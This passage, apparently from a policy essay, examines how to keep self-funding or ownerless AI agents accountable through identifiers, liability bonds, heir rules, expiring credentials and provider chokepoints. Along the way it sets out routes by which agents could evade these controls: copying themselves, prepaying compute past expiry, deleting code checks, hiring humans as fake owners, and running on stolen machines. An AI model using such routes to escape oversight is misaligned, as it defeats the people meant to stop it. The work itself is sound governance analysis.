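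The links between instances matter most for agents that create other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and ask its deployer who the user was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that common login tokens can't connect a sub-agent to its parent, or an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another. But Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also identify the user by tracing internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time. A user can also break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one.

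A service that receives an identifier has to check that the named deployer issued it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and digital signatures can do much of this. If someone steals a valid identifier, an innocent user could be blamed, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat identifiers as conclusive evidence.

Services could encourage agents to carry identifiers by limiting what an agent can do without one. Chan and colleagues would first restrict large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Such limits give an agent a reason to identify itself when renting a server or making a payment. These limits would have done little at Hugging Face, because an intruder bypasses the step where a service could require an identifier.

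Chan and colleagues also describe an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming online forums. The forums block it and report its identifier to the deployer, who shuts it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer might not respond. If the deployer has gone out of business, there is nobody left to receive the reports or to punish, but other services can still use the identifier to block the agent.

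The proposal is weakest for agents that people run on their own or rented machines, because these agents have no deployer to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue identifiers, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, but they leave the details to future work. A self-funding agent built on an open-weight model would belong to this group, so the agents most likely to become ownerless are also the hardest to identify.

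### Standards and company practice

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). On the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST is still requesting comments to help it decide what the project should cover.

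Several groups have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, applies existing login standards to agents. Ni and Liu (2026) discuss how to tie an agent's identity to its owner's. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, says that agents increasingly act "without a clear, durable, or verifiable connection to the human who authorized them". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers it too early to say whether such schemes will work at scale.

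Some companies already assign responsible people to their internal agents. Microsoft requires every agent identity in its business software to have a sponsor, a person or group who decides whether the agent is still needed. If the sponsor leaves, responsibility passes to the sponsor's manager. The agent keeps running with the same permissions, and Microsoft warns that the manager won't know about the transfer unless administrators set up notifications.

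An agent inherited by a manager still has an owner, because somebody could tell the manager to stop it. But the register can then list a responsible person who doesn't know the agent exists. Succession inside a company also depends on the employer knowing who has left and who comes next. If the company dissolves, there is no manager to inherit the agent.

### China's national identity system

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system designed to trace an agent to a person without telling the services it uses who that person is. The paper was written before the system's launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no results from use. The researchers work for organisations that built or run the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the business that operates it.

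The person first passes a face check with the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number but no name. The person then registers each agent's public key with the center, which issues a credential showing that the agent is registered to a verified person. The agent uses this credential to produce a new proof each time it calls a service that requires one, and the service keeps a record. For companies, a state registry of organisations takes the ministry's place.

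| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Any record of the agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agent's key and address | The person's name |
| Internet address registry | The agent's address and key | Any link to a person |
| Services the agent calls | Records of the agent's calls | The person's name |

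To identify someone, a legal authority has to compel the center to reveal the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. He and colleagues accept that this protects people from businesses but not from a state that can compel both bodies. Victims also have to rely on the authorities to find out whose agent harmed them.

He and colleagues expect people to register agents on behalf of others, for payment or under pressure, because every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts. The face check happens once per person, so one recruit could register any number of agents. The police would then trace a harmful agent to a real person who had little to do with it.

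The paper doesn't cover what happens when the registered person dies or the company dissolves. As described, the credential would stay valid, and tracing the agent would lead to a dead person's name. However, the center can revoke credentials without that person's help if an authorised government agency asks. Services that check credentials would then refuse the agent from its next call. An official record of the death or closure could trigger the request.

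The system might also make it harder for an ownerless agent to spread. Sub-agents that use the same connector, the program that links an agent to the identity system, share its credential. But the responsible person must register any copy that has its own connector, so a copy couldn't be registered after that person's death unless the agent could use their account. Agents could still use services that don't ask for credentials. He and his colleagues also say the rules do not yet settle which agencies may request a revocation or how somebody could appeal.

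### Liability, insurance and bonds

He and colleagues argue that accountability has legal force only if a harmful act can be reliably traced to a specific person. To compensate a victim, that person also needs to have money.

Under negligence, the victim has to show that the operator took less care than a reasonable person would. Launching a self-funding agent with no off switch might count as negligent, as might abandoning one without shutting it down. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the operator's agent caused the harm, however careful the operator was. This suits abandoned agents better, since evidence of what the operator knew and did may be hard to find years later.

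Both rules still require connecting the agent to a person. Qu and colleagues warn that this becomes harder as an agent changes its own code and produces offspring. Strict liability for the launch would help somewhat, because the victim would have to trace the offspring to the original agent but not explain how its behaviour changed. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not establish that the developers were liable, and it involved developers who could still be sued.

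Compulsory insurance would let victims claim compensation after the operator had disappeared, and it would give insurers a reason to require an off switch. But cover normally ends when premiums stop, unless the agent pays them from its own wallet. Insurers would also have very little claims history to use in setting premiums.

A bond avoids the problem of unpaid premiums because the operator deposits the money before launch. Suppose the law requires a company to place $300,000 with an independent trustee, and protects the deposit from the company's other creditors. The company goes bankrupt in the third year and nobody shuts down its agent. In the fifth year, the agent defrauds customers of $200,000. The company no longer exists, but the trustee repays the customers in full. Ignoring interest, $100,000 remains, and nobody is left to add to it. If the agent causes another $250,000 of losses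 a year later, those victims recover only 40% of what they lost.

The right bond size depends on whether the agent can copy itself. Suppose each running copy has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, an average loss of $10,000 a year. At 5% interest, a $300,000 bond earns $15,000 a year, so on average it could cover one copy indefinitely, although two early claims would exhaust it. Ten copies would cause average losses of $100,000 a year and use up the bond in a little over three years. A fixed bond therefore works much better for an agent that only persists than for one that multiplies. The law could require a separate bond for each copy, but hosting companies would have to check for the bond before renting out a machine.

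Bonds could also discourage abandonment if operators got the money back after shutting their agents down. It is hard to prove that no copy survives, so the trustee might need to keep the deposit for several more years. The cost would keep some harmless projects from launching, since few students or artists have $300,000 to set aside.

### People who would ignore the rules

Qu and colleagues' objection about anonymous, ideological and malicious developers also applies to these rules, since such people would not post a bond or register an identifier. This is a serious limit, because someone who wants an agent to be unstoppable is likely to avoid rules that make it easier to stop.

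But most people who have launched agents so far do not seem to fit this description. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as evidence that people deploy partly independent agents despite the legal risk. Andy Ayrey and Phala's team launched these projects openly, however, and neither defied a rule requiring a bond or an identifier. Qu and colleagues also expect early self-funding agents to send money back to their developers, who would then have income to lose. The booter studies suggest that some for-profit operators give up when the risk rises.

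Deterring only the law-abiding operators could make a large difference. In the earlier example of copying and takedown rates, a lineage that started with one instance died out with probability 0.8. If fifty operators each launch one such agent and the lineages fail independently, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 70,000. If liability stops 45 of the operators, the chance rises to 0.8^5, or about 1 in 3. Defenders would still need technical containment for any surviving agents, but they would have far fewer to find.

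### Wills for agents

Hu and Fangting imagine a rule that would keep a human owner attached to every agent on a blockchain. Their work is a fictional draft technical standard for Ethereum, dated 20 February 2035. They developed it by playing both the rule's designers and its attackers, with help from language models. The exercise can reveal ways such a rule might fail, but not how likely those failures are.

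Under the fictional standard, each owner names an heir, who can claim the agent when a registry receives proof of the owner's death. The process also starts if the keys are lost or if an organisation that owns an agent is abandoned. If the heir doesn't claim the agent in time, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a collectively governed commons, much as property without an heir can pass to the state. Hu and Fangting borrow part of this from a real Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, which lets an heir receive a person's tokens after the death is announced and a waiting period passes. Unlike a token, an agent can keep trading while people settle who owns it.

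Proof of death is an obvious target for attackers, who could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents, or hide a real death and keep using the owner's keys. The fictional designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses who risk their own money, giving the supposedly dead person time to object, and delaying transfers.

Hu and Fangting's most alarming objection is that automatic transfer on death could create a market in assassination. The objection is weakened by the fact that ordinary wills and life insurance also give people a financial motive for murder, though a blockchain might add a way to pay the killer anonymously.

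In the last round of the exercise, an agent creates a false owner for itself. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass face checks, and names a wallet it controls as the heir, so when the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself. The registry lists a verified human owner, but nobody can arrange to meet that person. Hu and Fangting conclude that stricter identity checks would only lead to better fakes.

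No agent is known to have recruited a person to pose as its owner. But identity checks like those that stopped the models in AISI's tests would be less of an obstacle to an agent that could pay a person to take them. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. The Chinese system has the same weakness when a human recruits the false owner.

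Hu and Fangting accept that compliance with the rule would be voluntary, because nobody can force an agent on an open blockchain to adopt the standard. An heir also gets only the powers that the owner had. If the owner gave up the ability to stop the agent, the heir would be responsible for an agent they could not stop, and would have good reason to refuse. Passing the agent to a commons might not help, since its members could stop voting, as in the abandoned organisations that the rule was meant to deal with.

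### Wild, owned and feral animals

Hu and Fangting call agents that have lost their owners "feral" and compare them to domesticated animals that have gone wild. In the legal tradition they describe, nobody owns a wild animal until somebody captures it, while the owner of a domesticated animal is responsible for the harm it does. Feral animals fall in between, and governments treat them differently depending on the species. The United States protects wild mustangs by law, for example, while feral pigs are killed as pests.

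The comparison with animals suggests several policies. Laws against abandoning animals resemble a rule that every agent must have an owner or heir. Under a rule of capture, whoever regains control of an ownerless agent could keep it, which could give people a financial reason to look for such agents. Pest control corresponds to stopping agents or cutting them off from services. Some people might campaign to protect an ownerless agent, as they do for mustangs.

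Animals can also do great harm while behaving normally. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States. An abandoned trading agent could similarly do harm by continuing to pursue profit as its owner intended.

Hu and Fangting think the comparison with animals breaks down mainly because a state can kill a feral pig as a last resort but can't remove a program from an immutable blockchain. This is true of smart contracts such as the Tornado Cash pools, but less so of AI agents, most of which run on computers that somebody can switch off.

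Capture fails for a different reason. Anyone who catches a feral horse can fence it in, but nobody can take possession of an agent whose keys are sealed inside a processor, just as nobody could own the immutable contracts in Van Loon. Where capture is possible, rewarding it might also encourage people to hijack agents whose owners are still alive, since agents can hold money and are therefore more tempting targets than feral horses.

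### Making the agent a legal person

If no owner can be found, a court might treat the agent as the defendant. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, without giving them human rights. People could sue the agent, and a court could fine or restrain it. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The main attraction is that victims would have a claim against the agent's own money.

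If only the agent is liable for harm it causes, the people who profit from it could use it to avoid paying for that harm. Suppose an agent makes a surplus of $200,000, sends $150,000 to its developer and keeps $50,000, then causes $180,000 of harm. Under that rule, the victims would get at most $50,000, or 28% of their losses, and the developer would keep its $150,000. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep people liable if they materially enabled the agent or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. The victims could then claim the other $130,000 from the developer.

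This version answers the objection well as long as the court can find the developer. If it can't, only the agent's money remains, and a court order alone can't move cryptocurrency out of a wallet. The court would need help from a company that can freeze the tokens or an exchange that holds them. An order to stop the agent would also have to go to its hosts, because an ownerless agent has no directors a judge could hold in contempt.

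Legal personality might also undermine the other proposals. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent with legal personality could be taxed, sued and bankrupted, but could also inherit. An agent could then lawfully own another agent without hiring a person to pose as the owner. A law requiring every agent to have an owner would have to specify that the owner be a human, or at least a company with humans in charge.

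### Duties in current law

Qu and colleagues say that legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal person, and usually hold developers, deployers or operators liable instead. Some existing duties would still have an effect after those people were gone.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues, who cite it, note that people may still not know which system it is. An agent could keep displaying this notice long after its deployer had vanished, but the notice wouldn't give a victim anyone to contact.

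Europe's digital identity law also limits how far a government could copy the Chinese system. According to He and colleagues, Article 5a(16)(a) of the eIDAS regulation, which covers digital identity wallets, forbids credential issuers, including governments, from obtaining data that would let them track a user's transactions without the user's explicit authorisation. They add that the technical design doesn't fully enforce this ban.

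In China, no law requires people to register their agents with the new identity system. He and colleagues claim that no jurisdiction that has addressed the question lets fully anonymous agents act with legal consequences. That seems to conflict with their own statement that registration is voluntary and the system does not prohibit unregistered agents.

Identity checks in finance are more established. He and colleagues say that remote financial services everywhere must verify their customers, and that international standards have eliminated anonymous bank accounts. These duties fall on the bank, which remains if an agent's operator dies or goes bankrupt. An agent that keeps its money in its own crypto wallet avoids these checks until it needs a bank or an exchange.

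## Proposals to limit how long and where agents can run

Some proposals would use the services around an agent to stop it when nobody is looking after it. This is similar to relying on banks, which still have to check their customers after an agent's operator has died. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made this case in an Atlantic article and then in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

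### Agents that people launch and forget

Most online services stop when the customer stops paying. A subscription therefore acts as a regular check, and it makes the customer traceable if something goes wrong. Zittrain notes that an agent's operator can avoid this check by paying in advance. People can already reserve a web address for ten years, and someone could buy ten years of computing too. They could also leave money to a program on a blockchain, much as people endow a cemetery plot. In one of his examples, somebody spends $500 on a bot that harasses a particular person wherever they appear online, and the bot might continue after its operator has forgotten the grudge.

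One of Zittrain's remedies is modeled on how the internet keeps misdirected data from circulating forever. Each packet of data carries a number called its time to live, which is at most 255. Every router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. Zittrain would give agents a similar limit. After a certain number of steps, an agent would stop until a person restarted it. Other services could read how many steps an agent had left, and an agent showing a million would attract suspicion.

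The rule works for packets because routers that the sender doesn't control do the counting. It limits only a single packet, since the sender can send another. An agent could similarly get around its limit by starting a new agent whenever its steps ran low, unless the new agent inherited only the steps that remained.

Zittrain also proposes labelling the traffic that agents send. The label would identify the traffic as an agent's and provide a way to reach whoever was behind it, possibly through an intermediary, as a car's licence plate does. To encourage labelling, the law could cap the liability of anyone who used it. The cap would attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but victims would bear any losses above it.

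### What standards bodies have taken up

Labelling has made more progress than time limits. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on it, described in *Web Bot Auth*. The group's main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), has an agent's provider publish a public key at a web address. The agent includes that address in each request and signs the request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise the agent on later visits.

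A blog guide, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI already signs requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business can check them. The working group had planned to send its specifications for approval in April 2026, but the main draft was still with the group in September.

The signatures would do little to control an ownerless agent. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and they write that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether it is harmless. Signing is optional, and an agent can abandon one address and set up another. The group's charter also excludes techniques for spotting bots that don't take part, and it covers websites meant for people, not the interfaces that programs use to deal with one another. Agents typically rent servers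 through those interfaces, so the group's work doesn't cover the purchases an agent most needs to survive.

A signed agent depends on its web address, which somebody has to keep renewing. If the operator dies and the registration lapses, websites that don't already hold the key can no longer check the agent's signature. But a stranger could then register the address and publish new keys there, much as Sekoia took over PlugX's abandoned server address.

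Proposals for time limits on agents are still early drafts. *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority by time and by value, and lists expiry among the ways a task can end. Two individuals wrote it, and it has no official standing. King (2026) covers how to issue an agent's credentials automatically, and how to suspend and revoke them. AITLP, another draft submitted to the IETF, would give each agent a bounded mandate and a managed lifecycle. An IETF working group has adopted a proposal by Kasselman and colleagues to apply existing login standards to agents.

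Companies already use credentials that expire within hours, mainly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Software usually renews them automatically, so a renewal doesn't show that the operator is still alive. Expiry can stop an ownerless agent only if a person must renew the credentials.

### How expiry would work

Suppose an operator launches an agent with a credential that lasts 30 days. The credential lets the agent spend $50 a day and run up to five copies, which share that allowance. The agent's cloud host, model provider and payment firm all check the credential before serving the agent. To renew the credential, the operator has to pass a face check or press a button on a physical security key.

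The operator dies on day 10. The agent keeps working for another 20 days and can spend up to $1,000 in that time. On day 30 nobody renews the credential, so all three services start refusing the agent, even if nobody has noticed or reported the death.

An agent could outlast its credential by buying computing in advance. If it costs $24 a day to run and has $26 a day left over, it could buy an extra $520 worth of computing in 20 days, enough to run until about day 51. Hosts could prevent this by refusing to sell computing for use after the credential expires.

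Copies need the same expiry date as the original. If each copy received a fresh 30 days instead, an agent could keep its lineage going forever by copying itself every 29 days, with no living operator and never more than two copies running. If all the copies expire together, the lineage ends however fast it multiplies, provided that no copy can run without the credential.

A shorter renewal period stops ownerless agents sooner but also stops more agents by mistake. If operators are equally likely to die on any day, an abandoned agent runs for an average of 15 days with monthly renewal and six months with yearly renewal. But if a living operator has a 2% chance of missing any given deadline, an agent with monthly renewal has about a 22% chance of being cut off at least once in a year. A week's grace period with reminders would help. If the operator also misses only 2% of the extended deadlines,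 that chance falls to about 0.5%. The grace period would help less when an operator is in hospital and misses both deadlines.

People may also approve renewals without thinking. Zittrain says users similarly accept permission requests without reading them because they want to get to the content. An operator with 40 agents that each need monthly renewal would face 480 approvals a year, and would soon be approving agents whose purpose they had forgotten. The renewals would then show that the operator was alive, but not that anyone was supervising the agents.

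### Who holds the limit

An expiry date in the agent's own code is easy to add and needs no cooperation from anyone but the developer. It would stop many agents that people forget about. But an agent that can edit its code can remove the date, as the laboratory worm removed a check that was hindering it. A developer who wants the agent to persist also won't include an expiry date.

If a service enforces the limit instead, the agent can avoid it only by finding another service that doesn't, so how well this method works depends on how many services take part.

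A smart contract could also enforce the limit. Marino and Juels suggest research into spending limits for agents, and into wallets that release money only when a human also signs. For example, an immutable contract could hold the agent's funds and pay out $50 a day, but only if the owner had signed within the past 30 days. The agent couldn't alter the contract, and no company would have to keep enforcing it. However, the contract would control only the money placed in it, so the agent could tell customers to pay into a different wallet.

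Marino and Juels also propose kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. Someone would need to hold the switch, and if only the agent held it, nobody could use it to override the agent.

### What each chokepoint can see and refuse

An agent that rents computing power usually relies on several companies, each of which can see a different part of its activity. A stablecoin is a token whose value is tied to a currency, usually the dollar.

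| Provider | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account, the payments, and the text sent to and from the model | Use of the model |
| Cloud host | The account, the payments, network traffic and processor use, but not data inside a sealed processor | A machine to run on |
| Payment firm or crypto exchange | The customer's name, the amounts and often the recipients | Transfers, and exchanges between cryptocurrency and ordinary money |
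| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of its token on a public blockchain, but mostly without names | Use of its token, by freezing an address |
| Domain registry | The servers a web address points to, and often the registrant's contact details | A working web address |

Payment firms have the strictest duties to check their customers. US rules require financial institutions to identify customers and block dangerous transactions. Marino and Juels note that regulators often impose similar duties on crypto exchanges and on companies that hold customers' keys. Allen and colleagues describe US guidance from 2013 under which businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency count as money transmitters, but people who only hold or spend it do not. An agent that pays its host directly in cryptocurrency could therefore avoid these checks.

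Stablecoin issuers are coming under similar rules. The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025 and which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to identify their customers and to be able to freeze tokens when legally ordered to. An issuer's direct customers are the people who buy tokens from it or redeem them, and a token can pass through many other wallets in between. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them.

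The companies that sell most web addresses must also verify a customer's email address or phone number under their contracts with ICANN, and a 2022 EU directive requires registries and sellers to verify registration data. An agent with a working email account might pass the simpler checks. Many agents don't need a web address because they only contact other people's services.

Cloud hosts and model providers are the companies best placed to control agents, but they have the weakest legal duties. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule by mid-2025. China has required providers of AI-generated content to verify users' identities since 2023. The EU AI Act has no general requirement that model providers do so. Many companies ask for a name and a payment card anyway, but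 Qu and colleagues list services, such as OpenRouter, that sell access to models or computing for cryptocurrency. If an agent buys from a reseller, the company that runs the model may see only the reseller's account.

### The DAO and the cost of stopping one contract

No company can refuse service to a contract on Ethereum, so stopping one may require the agreement of most of the network. This happened in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. Investors had put in about $150 million in Ether. In June, an attacker used a flaw in the code to withdraw roughly a third of it into a similar contract, whose rules locked it for about four weeks.

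Nobody could correct the code or reverse the withdrawals, so developers proposed changing the ledger. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents argued that a blockchain was worthless if a majority could rewrite it when they disliked a result. Some of them kept running the old version, which split the network in two. The attacker still had the coins on the old network, now known as Ethereum Classic.

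The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The fund held about 14% of all Ether, so a large part of the network had a reason to act, and the lock gave people time to argue. If an abandoned agent's contract defrauded a few hundred strangers, the network would be unlikely to respond the same way. Marino and Juels treat the possibility of such a reversal as a gap in the claim that blockchains are irreversible, but defenders can't rely on it.

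### Whether chokepoints are enough

One argument for relying on chokepoints is that an agent needs powerful processors for as long as it operates, and somebody has to supply them. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, observes that large language models are nearly unique among software in how much each copy costs to run. A worm such as Conficker, by contrast, needed almost nothing from the machines it infected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have disconnected them.

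Chokepoints can also work when some hosts don't enforce them. If 95% of cloud hosts refused agents that lack a valid credential, such an agent would need to try 20 hosts on average, which software can do in an afternoon. But the hosts that accept it could charge more. In the earlier example, an agent earned $12 a day and spent $10. If $8 of the $10 went on computing, a 25% price rise would use up its surplus and leave it no money for copies of itself. Hyperdimensional expects agents to bid the price of online freelance work down to subsistence level, in which case many would have margins this thin.

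Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread over several providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence." They add that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. If it loses its income, it could shut down most of its operations, run on its savings, and expand again when it finds a willing host.

Measures that make agents less common can also end particular lineages, so Qu and colleagues' distinction between the two is less sharp than it sounds. A lineage eventually dies out if chokepoints push its copying rate below the rate at which defenders remove copies. But Qu and colleagues are right that this won't prevent new launches. It also won't necessarily stop a single agent with large savings and one loyal host, because that agent doesn't need to make copies.

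Hyperdimensional goes further and argues that agents no human controls are inevitable. Its evidence is that the abilities they need are useful and improving, and that some wealthy people have told its author they intend to release such agents. This is good evidence that somebody will try, but it doesn't show how long the agents would survive if most hosts refused to run them.

The essay opposes a complete ban, arguing that agents excluded from lawful work would turn to crime. It proposes giving every agent a lasting identifier, letting law-abiding agents trade even if they have no owner, and blacklisting criminal agents and freezing their assets. However, Qu and colleagues warn that even when legal work is available, an agent designed to earn money may discover that illegal work pays better. Blacklisting could make illegal work less profitable, but only for agents that need the services enforcing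 the blacklist.

### Open-weight models and stolen computing

A model provider can't cut off an agent that runs on an open-weight model. The agent still needs a host, and it probably needs more powerful machines because it has to run the model itself. The payment firm, stablecoin issuer and domain registry keep whatever power they have over it.

An agent that runs on stolen computing power has no cloud account of its own to close, and it doesn't need money to rent servers, so freezing its funds may hardly affect it. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can still refuse to serve it.

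An agent that runs an open-weight model on machines it has broken into can avoid all five companies in the table. The owners of the machines and the operators of their networks can still stop it with existing defences against worms. Owners may notice that their processors are busy, and the break-ins give police a clear legal reason to intervene, including by removing the agent remotely under a warrant.

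Chokepoints and expiry therefore work best against agents that pay their own expenses and mostly obey the law. These may well be the most common ownerless agents, since an operator's death can turn any ordinary business agent into one. Neither measure would stop someone who set out to build a worm.

### What the controls would cost

Checks on agents require information about people. Hyperdimensional accepts that tracing agents to their users would also require an identifier for each human user. It would protect anonymous speech but end anonymous access to large amounts of computing. A system could confirm that a customer is human without revealing a name, though this would make it harder to find the operator later. Marino and Juels want controls on cryptocurrency to apply only to agents, so that other users will accept the controls. But agents are hard to distinguish from people on a blockchain,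 so many of the controls would affect everyone.

Mistaken shutdowns could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a cloud company hosts a million agents, of which 100 are ownerless, and its detection system catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the company shut down every flagged agent, it would shut down 99 ownerless agents and 9,999 others, so about 99% of the shutdowns would be mistakes. It could reduce the damage by first giving the operator of each flagged agent a week to respond, which would amount to an expiry date for flagged agents only.

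Even a correct shutdown can hurt people who depend on the agent. An abandoned agent might be managing customers' savings or processing a small company's orders. Park and Siddique distinguish between an agent's authority to start new tasks and its authority over tasks it has already accepted. A wind-down rule could use this distinction. When its credential lapsed, the agent would stop taking new customers but have two more weeks to finish its work and return any money. This would hurt customers less than a sudden stop, but it would also give a harmful agent two more weeks to act, so hosts would need the power to skip this period.

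Whoever controls the renewal of credentials has power over every agent that needs them. A government could order the issuer to refuse agents that help journalists or political opponents, and a large technology company that issued credentials could delay those of its competitors' agents. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could renew a criminal's agents indefinitely. Park and Siddique recommend against requiring a single worldwide registry or identity provider. Several issuers would each have less power, but an agent refused by one could apply to the most lenient. Notice, a right of appeal and published shutdown figures would reduce the risk of abuse without creating that problem.

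### Who could remove an agent across borders

Suppose an ownerless agent runs on rented machines in three countries. A court in the first country can order the local host to shut down its machine. It can't normally compel hosts in the other two, so its government has to formally request legal assistance, which often takes months. If each copy of the agent makes another every ten days, a three-month wait allows nine generations.

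A few companies can act faster and more widely than states. A cloud company with data centres in all three countries could close the agent's accounts everywhere on the same day, and the stablecoin issuer could freeze the agent's savings wherever its copies were running. States have the legal authority to compel a shutdown, but only within their own borders. A workable system would need both that authority and the companies' reach, so that a court in one country could get a quick response from companies whose services extend to the others.

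Recent international plans deal mainly with evidence and identification. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, helps countries obtain electronic evidence from one another. It does not let one country delete software on another's machines. The IETF drafts could help investigators recognise an agent, but the IETF has no power to make anyone shut it down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends ways to trace agents across time and between systems. This would help investigators find an agent's copies but would not settle who may remove them.

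Sekoia's method for PlugX is a more modest model, in which each country decides whether to clean the machines on its own territory. For an AI agent, countries could agree in advance on a contact who answers within a day, what proof a host needs before it acts, and how to restore an agent stopped by mistake. Any country that stayed out could still become a refuge for agents. The others could refuse traffic and payments from hosts there, but this would also cut off those hosts' legitimate customers.
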